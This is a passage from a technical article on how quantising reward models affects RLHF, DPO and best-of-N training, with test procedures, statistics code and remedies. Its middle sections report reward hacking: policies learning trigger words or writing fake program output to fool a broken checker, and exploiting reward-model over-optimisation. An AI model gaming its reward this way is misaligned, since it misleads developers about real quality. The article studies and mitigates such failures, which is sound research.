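Subtracting the mean removes a uniform shift in the scores, and dividing by the standard deviation removes a uniform shrinkage, but neither removes errors that differ between answers. In the last row, the order of the answers hasn't changed, but the push towards the second answer has tripled.

Quantisation distorts advantages more when the scores in a group are close together. With NF4 on the 0.6B Skywork model, σ was 1.31 for the difference between two scores, which implies an error of about 0.93 in each score if the errors are independent. If the 16-bit scores in a group have a standard deviation of 2, the quantised advantages correlate with the originals at about 0.91. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.47. As training makes a policy's answers more alike, their scores may move closer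 together, and the same σ would then distort the advantages more. The actual distortion could be smaller, because similar answers probably share part of their rounding error.

With only two answers per prompt, the higher-scoring answer always gets +1 and the other −1, however close the scores were. Every flip therefore reverses an update at full strength, and the churn on the policy's own answers is exactly the share of prompts whose updates are the opposite of those the 16-bit model would give.

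A variant called Dr. GRPO skips the division by the standard deviation. Nearly tied scores then produce small updates, which limits the harm from noise, but shrunken scores also produce smaller updates.

### Shrinking scores under a KL penalty

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) usually trains a second network to predict the score that an answer will get, and it pushes towards answers that beat the prediction. The prediction absorbs a uniform shift. Shrinkage is more of a problem because of the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving too far from the model it started as. The quantity that training tries to maximise is

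average reward − β × KL,

where KL measures the distance between the two models' answer probabilities and β sets the strength of the penalty. If quantisation shrinks every reward r to 0.62 of its size, this becomes

0.62 r − β × KL = 0.62 × (r − 1.61 β × KL).

Multiplying the whole objective by a constant doesn't change which policy is best, so shrinking the scores has the same effect as making the penalty 1.6 times as strong. The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.5, if one answer scores 1 point more than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of 7.4. After shrinkage, the factor for the same pair is 3.5, so the policy learns the same preference more weakly.

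The factor of 0.62 is the most extreme that Shewale and colleagues measured, and it came from the 0.6B model with RTN. At a more typical 0.95, the penalty is only 5% stronger, which few people would notice. A user can compensate by lowering β or rescaling the scores, though rescaling also enlarges the errors.

All of this depends on where the training program applies the penalty. *OR Else* (Rane, Tyagi and Manry, 2026) compared two common arrangements. Its PPO runs subtracted the penalty from the rewards, as above. Its GRPO runs normalised the scores first, which cancels the shrinkage, and then applied the penalty separately. PPO programs that standardise the reward model's scores before subtracting the penalty are also protected.

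### Changed labels in DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of answers marked "chosen" and "rejected", without scoring answers during training. If a quantised reward model marks the pairs, its errors remain in the dataset as wrong labels.

When the pairs are fixed in advance, each flip swaps the labels on one pair. Churn of 12.3%, the highest that Shewale and colleagues measured for a scalar model, would swap the labels on about one pair in eight. If the swapped pairs were typical, each would cancel an unswapped one, leaving roughly 75% of the signal. In practice they are mostly near-ties, where a swap does less harm. But DPO doesn't use the score margin, so a pair with a margin of 0.1 trains the policy in the same way as one with a margin of 5.

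Swapped labels aren't necessarily less accurate. The Llama-based 1B model made only one more mistake on RewardBench after NF4 conversion, so its labels would have contained about as many mistakes as before, some of them on different examples.

Many developers let the reward model pick the answers as well as label them. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) sampled 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. They labelled the highest-scoring answer "chosen" and a randomly drawn lower-ranked answer "rejected". Quantising the reward model can change either selection. When Shewale and colleagues chose among 16 candidates, quantisation changed the winner on 16.5 to 70.0% of problems. A quantised model might therefore build a very different dataset, although most of the replacements would probably be about as good.

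Frick and colleagues also measured how much the choice of reward model affects training. They labelled the same prompts with nine reward models, trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each dataset and collected 12,190 blind votes from users of Chatbot Arena, a site that compares chatbots. The best copy scored 1216 and the worst 1172, a 44-point gap that means winning about 56% of head-to-head votes. The original model scored 1178, so four of the nine datasets brought no measurable benefit. Separately trained reward models disagree far more than two versions of the same one, so 44 points is a generous upper guess for the effect of quantisation.

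Among these nine models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the final votes. Accuracy on a large set of human preferences was the best predictor of those votes. An unchanged RewardBench score after quantisation is therefore only weak evidence that a labeller still works as well as before.

### Why this isn't ordinary label noise

A quantised reward model makes the same error each time it scores the same text, apart from the tiny effects of batch size. *QeRL* (2025), which describes a method for training 4-bit language models, calls quantisation noise "static and deterministic" for this reason. Averaging repeated scores therefore does little to reduce the error, whereas averaging ratings from several people helps because when one misjudges an answer, others may get it right.

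Errors on different texts can still cancel out. If quantisation raises some scores and lowers others in a pattern too intricate for a policy to learn, the errors will act much like random noise over thousands of answers. If it instead raises the score of every answer that contains a bulleted list, training will reward lists at every step, and the policy will soon write mostly lists.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this distinction on arithmetic problems, where a program can check every answer. They deliberately broke the checker in several ways and trained language models with the resulting rewards, which were always 0 or 1:

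- When the checker made random mistakes, learning slowed down but ended at about the same accuracy.
- When it accepted wrong answers that were close to the right number, training stalled. By about step 50 it was accepting almost every wrong answer, so there was little left to learn from.
- When it accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the policy learned to start with that word, and accuracy stalled below its normal level.
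- When it accepted any answer containing "python", the policy wrote fake program output with arbitrary numbers in it, and accuracy collapsed.

The initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. A trigger that was rare at the start could still ruin training once the policy found it. Egashira and colleagues also tried an error that was a fixed function of the text but practically impossible to exploit, and it only delayed learning.

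In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) similarly concluded that what matters most is whether the policy can find an error and reproduce it. Random errors often did surprisingly little harm. In one study they reviewed, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of the questions reversed, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B was less robust, and its performance collapsed with 30% reversed.

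*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses training with rewards of 0 or 1 from a checker that makes random errors. It defines J as 1 minus the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, minus the share of right answers that it rejects. Under GRPO, the average advantage of right answers over wrong ones is J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. Training therefore favours right answers when J is positive and wrong answers when J is negative. If a checker misjudged 12.3% of right answers and 12.3% of wrong answers at random, J would be about 0.75, which should slow training without stopping it.

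This makes the churn figures look fairly safe, but only if the quantisation errors have no pattern that a policy can exploit. They do seem to have some pattern, since NF4 moved the GRM margins in a consistent direction in the persuasive-answer experiment, though that direction happened to be a good one. Nobody seems to have checked whether quantised reward models give too much credit for features such as length, formatting or stock phrases.

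The same doubt applies to corrections designed for random errors. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) corrected the training updates using estimates of how often the checker wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects answers. This helped, but it assumes these rates are the same for all answers of a given correctness. That assumption may not hold for quantisation, which reverses near-ties far more often than clear preferences. Gupta and Joshi report that one such correction failed on wrong labels that followed a model's own mistakes, even when it was given the true error rates.

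### Over-optimisation

Even unquantised reward models have exploitable flaws. As a policy learns to raise its score, the score eventually stops tracking quality, a problem called reward over-optimisation. Bai and colleagues checked for it by training a policy on one reward model and scoring its answers with another. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the two scores agreed early in training but diverged at high rewards, where the model used for training scored the policy's answers too highly. Larger reward models were substantially more robust.

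The failures can be severe. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which developers used a process reward model as the only reward for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, and the policy's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2%. Another policy trained with a process reward model lost 43% of its gain in reward when its answers were rephrased, so a good part of the gain came from wording.

A quantised reward model keeps most of the original's flaws and adds some of its own. The original flaws are probably the larger problem, because even the 0.6B Skywork model got more RewardBench pairs wrong at 16 bits than it reversed when quantised to NF4. But optimising against a reward model favours answers it scores too highly, even if such errors are rare on a benchmark.

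Best-of-N sampling favours answers that quantisation scores too high. Suppose that 64 candidates have 16-bit scores with a standard deviation of 2, and that quantisation adds an independent error to each, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.93. The winner's score will be about 0.9 too high on average, because candidates with positive errors are more likely to be selected. Training has a stronger effect, since the policy can learn to write more of the kinds of answers that quantisation overrates.

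Benchmarks run before training can't show how a reward model's churn will change as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. Churn could also depend on the strength of the policy, and it could rise or fall as the policy improves.

### The missing experiment

The direct test would be to train two copies of one policy, one with a 16-bit reward model and one with its quantised version, and compare them using human raters or a checker that neither copy was trained on. No published study appears to have done this.

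Rane and colleagues came closest, training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with PPO and GRPO on a reward model whose transformer layers stayed frozen at 4 bits. Both algorithms ran normally, with average final scores over three runs of 0.195 for PPO and 0.488 for GRPO. But they had no 16-bit copy for comparison, and the scores came from the same reward model used in training, so they would have risen even if the policies had learned to exploit its errors. They also trained the scalar head on top of the 4-bit layers, which lets the head adapt to the rounding. This doesn't happen when someone downloads a reward model and converts it.

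A proper comparison would also have to separate shrinkage in the scores from noise. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) describes experiments that put every reward model on the same scale before training, so that differences in scale couldn't distort the comparison. Without that step, a policy trained on the quantised copy might move less under the KL penalty only because the scores had shrunk, and its developers could mistake this for a change in the reward model's judgement.

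### Quantised policies

A search for "quantisation" and "reinforcement learning" mostly turns up work on quantising the policy, with some encouraging results. *QeRL* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with its weights in NVFP4 and a small set of trainable 16-bit weights on top. The model scored 88.5% on GSM8K, compared with 88.1% for the same method at 16 bits. Adding random noise that changed on every pass raised the quantised model's score to 90.8%, close to the 91.2% from training all the weights at 16 bits.

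*QeRL* attributes the benefit to exploration. Rounding errors flatten the policy's probabilities, so it samples more varied answers, and training then favours the ones with high rewards. This works because the rewards came from fixed rules, which the rounding didn't affect. Errors in a reward model change which answers count as good, so there is no reason to expect them to bring the same benefit.

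Quantising policies also gives mixed results. Kumar, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Quantization on Large Reasoning Model Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3 models on mathematics. The 16-bit 8B policy earned an average test reward of 0.594. Converting it to NF4 after training lowered the reward only to 0.581, while rounding the weights to 8 bits throughout training lowered it to 0.496.

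Other losses come from writing answers at one precision and updating the weights at another. *HiFloat4 Format for End-To-End Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-3B reached 87.0% on GSM8K with everything at 16 bits. With 16-bit writing and 4-bit updates in the HiFloat4 format, it reached 86.9%. With 4-bit writing and 16-bit updates, it reached 78.0% in HiFloat4 and 50.6% in MXFP4. *QUADS* (2026) addresses a similar mismatch in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

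A quantised reward model doesn't cause this mismatch, because it only scores finished answers and the algorithm never compares its probabilities with the policy's. Keeping the policy at 16 bits and quantising only the reward model avoids the problems in these studies, but the studies don't show how the changed scores will affect what the policy learns.

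## Testing a quantised reward model and limiting the damage

Published flip rates are a poor guide to a new workload. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) rounded the weights of Laya, a small model that picks one of several options, to 4 bits. This changed 4.3% of its decisions on data like its training data and 21.4% on questions from public benchmarks. Laya was close to guessing on the benchmark questions, which probably explains much of the gap, but a reward model may also be less confident on unfamiliar text. Operators therefore need to test a quantised model on the kind of answers it will score.

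### The test

1. Collect 200 to 500 pairs of answers from the intended workload, the number Shewale and colleagues recommend. Leave out any text that the quantiser used for calibration.
2. Score every pair with the 16-bit model and the quantised one, using the same program, token IDs, batches and head precision.
3. Score the pairs again with the 16-bit model at another batch size, and again with the quantised model after restarting the server.
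4. Compute the margins and compare them.

The pairs should resemble the comparisons the model will be used for. For best-of-N sampling, they should come from the generator whose answers the model will rank, and many should compare answers near the top of the ranking. For a process reward model, the script should combine the step scores in the usual way before computing a margin.

If `s16` and `sq` hold the two models' scores, with the better answer of each pair in the first column, the main statistics take a few lines:

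```python
m16 = s16[:, 0] - s16[:, 1]
mq  = sq[:, 0] - sq[:, 1]
flip    = m16 * mq < 0
churn   = flip.mean()
harmful = (flip & (m16 > 0)).sum()
helpful = (flip & (m16 < 0)).sum()
sigma   = (mq - m16).std()
near    = (abs(m16) < 2 * sigma).mean()
```

The last line gives the share of pairs in the near-tie band. Exact ties don't count as flips here.

Only the counts of harmful and helpful flips require knowing which answer is better. An operator without labels can compute the other measures first, then ask someone to judge only the flipped pairs, without telling them which model preferred which answer. If 20 of 500 pairs flip, that person makes 20 judgements.

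Rank correlation needs more than two answers per prompt. With only two, it can only be 1 or −1, and its average tells the operator nothing that churn doesn't. For 50 or so of the prompts, it is worth scoring 8 to 16 answers each. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) describes a similar test, which used Spearman's correlation to measure how far a reward model's rankings changed when parts of the input were missing. If d is the difference between an answer's two ranks and n is the number of answers,

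ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

The script should compute ρ for each prompt and then average the results. Pooling all prompts would give a higher figure because some prompts get high scores for every answer, but the reward model is only used to compare answers to the same prompt.

The rank correlation ρ can stay high even when the top answer changes. If the top two of 16 answers swap places and the rest stay put, ρ is still 0.997, but a best-of-16 system returns a different answer. Xiao and Cao (2026), in *When Does Low-Bit Quantization Preserve the Decisions of Vector Search?*, found a more extreme case in a search system that ranks texts by similarity. One change to its 2-bit format raised the rank correlation from 0.75 to 0.91, but also raised wrong comparisons involving the nearest text from 5.8% to 8.8%. The operator should therefore also count how often the top answer changes and, where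 answers have a checkable result, how often that result changes.

When the workload has few labelled answers, Malik and colleagues' *RewardBench 2* is a useful supplement. Most of its subsets pair one correct answer with three wrong ones, but the Ties subset has questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A flip between "red" and "green" is harmless there, unlike a flip between "red" and a wrong answer.

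A reward model meant for reinforcement learning needs one more check, because a policy can exploit errors that follow a pattern. The operator can subtract each answer's 16-bit score from its quantised score and check whether, among answers to the same prompt, the difference rises with length or with the use of bulleted lists or stock phrases. With 1,000 answers, a correlation of about 0.06 would be unlikely to arise by chance.

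### When the 16-bit model doesn't fit

If the 16-bit model is too big for the card, setting `device_map="auto"` lets Transformers offload some of the weights to system RAM and copy them to the GPU when needed.

Offloading makes text generation very slow because the program has to copy the offloaded weights to the GPU again for every token. Scoring is much less affected because the program copies them only once per batch. For a 27B model on a 24 GB card, about 35 of the 54.5 GB of weights stay in system RAM. A PCIe 4.0 slot moves roughly 25 GB per second, so each copy takes about 1.4 seconds. A test with 500 pairs has 1,000 answers, or 63 batches of 16, so copying adds about a minute and a half, or less than five minutes at a third of that speed. For offline scoring in large batches, offloading may be fast enough to make quantisation unnecessary.

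A 72B model needs well over 100 GB of system RAM for this, so renting two 80 GB cards for a short time is often easier. Scoring takes minutes, and downloading the model will probably take longer. The operator should score the pairs with both versions on the rented machine, then score them again with the quantised version on the local card. Any differences between the two quantised runs come from the change of machine.

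### How much the 16-bit model varies by itself

Rescoring with the 16-bit model at another batch size gives its baseline churn, which isn't always small. *Factorized Context Attention* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B changed 5 or 6 of its answers to 225 multiple-choice questions when the batch size went from 1 to 8. That is over 2%, more than the 8B Skywork model's churn at 4 bits. Repeating a run at the same batch size gave identical scores.

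Much of this noise comes from BF16's coarse rounding. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained 180 text classifiers and changed only the batch shape. No labels changed in 32-bit arithmetic. In BF16, the predicted probabilities moved by up to 57 percentage points, and the labels that changed were mostly close calls. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that token probabilities varied roughly five to eleven times as much in BF16 as in FP16 when the batch size changed. If the baseline is too noisy, running both versions of the model in FP16 arithmetic may help, provided its values don't overflow.

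The quantised model needs its own repeat runs. Blagojevich and Sunderland started the NVFP4 version of their 27B decision model three times with identical settings. The first run differed from each of the others on 22 of 2,400 decisions, while the second and third differed from each other on only 4. One repeat can therefore make a server look much steadier than it is. The three runs differed from the 16-bit model on 137, 139 and 137 decisions, so restarting changed which close calls flipped but hardly changed how many.

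It is clearer to report the churn and the baseline side by side than to subtract the baseline from the churn, because flips from different causes can cancel. For example, the FP8 version of the 9B decision model differed from the 16-bit model on 51 decisions when both ran in vLLM, but on only 47 when the 16-bit model ran in Transformers.

### Twenty flips in 500 pairs

Suppose the quantised model flips 20 of 500 pairs. The measured churn is 4.0%, but another 500 pairs from the same workload would give a slightly different figure. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval for the true rate:

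(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 0.04, n = 500 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from 2.6% to 6.1%. With 8 flips in 200 pairs, the churn is also 4.0%, but the interval is wider, from 2.0% to 7.7%. Even a test with no flips in 500 pairs is consistent with a true churn of up to 0.7%.

These intervals assume that the pairs are independent. Ten pairs of answers to the same prompt provide less information than ten pairs from different prompts. If prompts repeat, the script should resample whole prompts, with all their pairs, at random with replacement a few thousand times, recompute the churn each time, and use the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Shewale and colleagues did this for their mathematics problems.

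Suppose that 13 of the 20 flips were harmful and 7 helpful. Accuracy fell by 6 pairs, or 1.2 points. McNemar's test compares this split with 20 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of 7 or fewer heads is 137,980 / 1,048,576, or 0.132. Doubling it to include 7 or fewer tails gives p = 0.26, so a 13:7 split is weak evidence of harm. A 15:5 split would give p = 0.04.

A p-value of 0.26 also doesn't show that the model is safe, because the 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of about 2.9 points to a gain of 0.5. If 65% of flips are harmful, as in this example, the test needs about 85 flips to have an 80% chance of detecting the loss of accuracy, which takes about 2,100 pairs at 4% churn. A test of 500 pairs can estimate churn and catch serious damage, but it usually can't settle whether a small loss of accuracy is real.

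Testing many conversions also produces false alarms. Shewale and colleagues ran 66 McNemar tests. Of these, 41 gave p below 0.05, but only 33 remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

### Predicting churn on new answers

Shewale and colleagues checked how well such a test predicts churn on answers it didn't include. They compared three predictions. The simplest uses the measured churn unchanged. Another uses the noise formula Φ(−|m|/σ) with a measured σ. The third fits a logistic curve to the measured flips,

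P(flip) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b|m|))),

where a and b are fitted numbers. The table gives the average error in the predicted churn, in percentage points. "Persuasive" refers to the mathematics problems with deliberately misleading solutions.

| Measured on | Predicting | Measured churn | Noise formula | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 RewardBench pairs | other RewardBench pairs | 0.99 | 2.35 | 0.96 |
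| 500 RewardBench pairs | other RewardBench pairs | 0.73 | 2.29 | 0.67 |
| 200 persuasive problems | other persuasive problems | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| 500 persuasive problems | other persuasive problems | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| all of RewardBench | persuasive problems | 3.40 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| all persuasive problems | RewardBench | 3.40 | 1.10 | 1.55 |

On RewardBench, measuring churn on 200 pairs predicted churn on the rest to within about a point, roughly the error expected from chance with so few pairs. The noise formula did worse because it predicts too many flips. On the persuasive problems, the formula did better than direct measurement with 200 problems, but its advantage nearly disappeared with 500.

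The measured churn rate was off by 3.4 points when applied to a different type of text. RewardBench has many more close pairs than the persuasive problems. Both formulas can adjust for this because they start from the margins of the new pairs, whereas a single rate can't. The test covered only two datasets, so it is modest evidence that either formula will transfer to a third.

Its practical use is also limited, because the formulas in this test used the 16-bit margins of the new pairs, and anyone who has those can score the same pairs with the quantised model and count the flips. Repeating the test is better than extrapolating from an old one. The margin is more useful for finding the pairs most likely to flip. On RewardBench, if one pair flipped and another didn't, the flipped pair had the smaller 16-bit margin about 93% of the time. Khan and Tiwari found a figure of 91% for Laya at 4 bits.

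### A better quantiser or more bits

If churn is too high, the easiest fix is to convert the model again with a different 4-bit method. NF4 is the natural replacement for FP4 or RTN because it takes no more memory. GPTQ is also worth trying, but its results were less consistent, so the newly converted model needs the same test.

The 8B to 72B models in the memory table need 1.7 to 1.9 times as much memory at 8 bits as at 4. Results from the decision models suggest that moving to 8 bits should reduce churn, but a bad 8-bit conversion can be worse than a good 4-bit one. PyTorch's dynamic INT8 quantisation for CPUs changed 30% of Laya's decisions, almost entirely because of one layer. Keeping that layer at 32 bits reduced the figure to 2.9%.

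Shewale and colleagues also tried tuning the 4-bit scales to preserve margins, with a method they call MarginTune. It adjusts the scale of each group of weights over 300 to 800 training steps, using the 16-bit model's margins as the target. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the method computes gradients as if the rounding step weren't there.

Starting from RTN, MarginTune reduced σ by 11 to 19% and undid 25 to 35% of the extra errors that quantisation caused on persuasive answers. Starting from GPTQ, it changed σ by between −2% and +7% and left the errors the same or slightly worse. Even the gain on RTN may not have come from targeting margins, because Shewale and colleagues couldn't clearly separate it from the effect of simply matching the scores. Other approaches, such as rotating the activations or learning where to clip large weights, might still work.

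### Leaving near-ties out of training data

A developer who uses the quantised model to label preference data can discard the pairs it scores almost equally. For Qwen3-0.6B with NF4, dropping every pair with a 16-bit margin below 2σ would discard a quarter of the pooled comparisons and reduce churn from 3.8% to about 0.1% among the rest. For the 8B model, dropping 7% of the pairs would remove every flip.

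In practice the developer has only the quantised margins, but the filter should still work. To flip a pair, the error must cancel the 16-bit margin and then push the score difference past zero. A flipped pair can therefore have a quantised margin of at least 2σ only if the error was larger than 2σ, which is rare. Fresh test pairs can confirm this. If 375 of them have quantised margins above the cut-off and none has flipped, the true flip rate above the cut-off is below 0.8% with 95% confidence. Xiao and Cao similarly use held-out data to decide which quantised comparisons a search system can accept.

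The main drawback of this filter is the lost data. The policy may learn distinctions from close pairs that it wouldn't learn from obvious ones, and no published experiment compares training with and without the filter on a quantised model's labels. The filter makes most sense for a developer who has more pairs than the training run needs.

### Rescoring the top candidates

In best-of-N sampling, the quantised model can score every candidate, and a 16-bit model can then choose among the best few. Shewale and colleagues tested this with 32 candidates for each of 1,000 mathematics problems. The 16-bit model rescored the top-scoring candidate and every other candidate whose score was close to the top score. In the first two rescoring rows below, "close" means within half of σ.

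| First scorer | Second scorer | Rescored per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, RTN | none | 0 | 80.03% |
| 0.6B, 16-bit | none | 0 | 81.02% |
| 8B, 16-bit | none | 0 | 81.77% |
| 0.6B, RTN | 0.6B, 16-bit | about 9 | 80.82% |
| 0.6B, RTN | 8B, 16-bit | about 9 | 81.49% |
| 0.6B, 16-bit | 8B, 16-bit | about 6 | 81.71% |

Rescoring about nine candidates with the model's 16-bit version recovered 0.79 of the 0.99 points lost to quantisation. Using the 8B model instead recovered 84% of the gap between the two models.

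A simpler rule, which always rescores the top k candidates, did at least as well as the margin rule. With the 8B model rescoring the same number of candidates, top-k accuracy was 0.35 points higher (95% interval 0.00 to 0.71). Top-k also picked the 8B model's highest-scoring candidate on 59.5% of problems, compared with 56.1% for the margin rule. The rules differ only in how many candidates they take from the top of the same ranking for each problem. Top-k also doesn't need σ, so there is little reason to use anything more complicated.

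Whether rescoring saves time depends on the speed of the first scorer. If it is R times as fast as the second, and the second rescores a fraction g of the candidates, the saving compared with using the second model for everything is

1 − 1/R − g.

With R = 5.03 and g = 0.276, the saving is 52.5%. This is an estimate from separate speed measurements, because Shewale and colleagues didn't time the combined system. Quantisation contributed nothing to the saving, since the 0.6B model scored equally fast in BF16 and in 4 bits. Leaving the small model at 16 bits would have given better accuracy with fewer rescored candidates, as the last row of the table shows.

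If both scorers are versions of the same model, R is often close to 1. Rescoring then takes about 28% longer than using the 16-bit model for everything. Rescoring makes sense only when the 16-bit model is much slower or more expensive to use, for example because it runs on a rented machine.

The same approach worked for the 9B decision model. Blagojevich and Sunderland sent its least confident decisions, 17 to 18% of the total, to the 16-bit version, and 99.5 to 99.7% of the final decisions then matched. On their private business data, they had to send 26 to 30%.

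### An 8B model in NF4 or a 4B model in BF16

Sometimes the best remedy is a smaller model at 16 bits. On RewardBench, the 8B Skywork model scored 94.87% in NF4 and the 4B model scored 94.91% in BF16, a difference of one pair in 2,985. The 8B model has 6.95 billion weights in its linear layers and 0.62 billion in its embedding table, which stays at 16 bits. The memory for each is therefore

- 8B in NF4: 6.95 × 4.127 / 8 + 0.62 × 2 = 4.8 GB
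- 4B in BF16: 4.02 × 2 = 8.0 GB.

The table adds the other ways of running the two models. The last column counts the operations in the linear layers.

| Model and format | Weights | RewardBench accuracy | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, BF16 | 15.1 GB | 95.08% | 13.9 billion |
| 8B, 8-bit | 8.2 GB | not measured | 13.9 billion |
| 4B, BF16 | 8.0 GB | 94.91% | 7.3 billion |
| 8B, NF4 | 4.8 GB | 94.87% | 13.9 billion |
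| 4B, 8-bit | 4.4 GB | not measured | 7.3 billion |
| 4B, NF4 | 2.7 GB | 94.47% | 7.3 billion |

On a 12 or 16 GB card, the 4B model in BF16 is the better choice. It should score nearly twice as fast as the 8B model in NF4, because NF4 doesn't reduce the 8B model's arithmetic, and its scores contain no quantisation error. On an 8 GB card, the 4B model in BF16 won't fit with room for activations, so the choice is between the 8B model in NF4 and the 4B model in 8 bits. The 4B model should again be faster if the card supports 8-bit arithmetic, but its accuracy at 8 bits is a guess. On a 24 GB card, the 8B model fits at 16 bits, so it doesn't need quantising.

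The 4B model does so well here because the 8B model's lead was tiny. At 16 bits the 8B model got five more pairs right, but it got six fewer right after quantisation to NF4. A larger lead can survive quantisation. Blagojevich and Sunderland's 27B decision model was 1.47 points more accurate than the 9B model at 16 bits, and still 1.45 points ahead after conversion to Q4_K_M. The converted model took up less space than the 16-bit 9B model but took 3.4 times as long per decision.

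RewardBench may understate the 8B model's lead because both models score close to the maximum. Malik and colleagues found that reward models score about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* than on the original, and that larger models generally do better there. Before choosing, a buyer should compare the two options on a harder set of labelled pairs, preferably from their own workload.

A team that has already set cut-offs or labelled data with the 8B model's scores has another reason to keep that model. Converting it to NF4 will probably disrupt that work less than switching to the 4B model, even though the two options have the same accuracy. Models of different sizes can disagree far more than two versions of one model. The 27B and 9B decision models gave different answers to 13.3% of questions at 16 bits, while the 27B model and its NVFP4 version differed on 4.8%.
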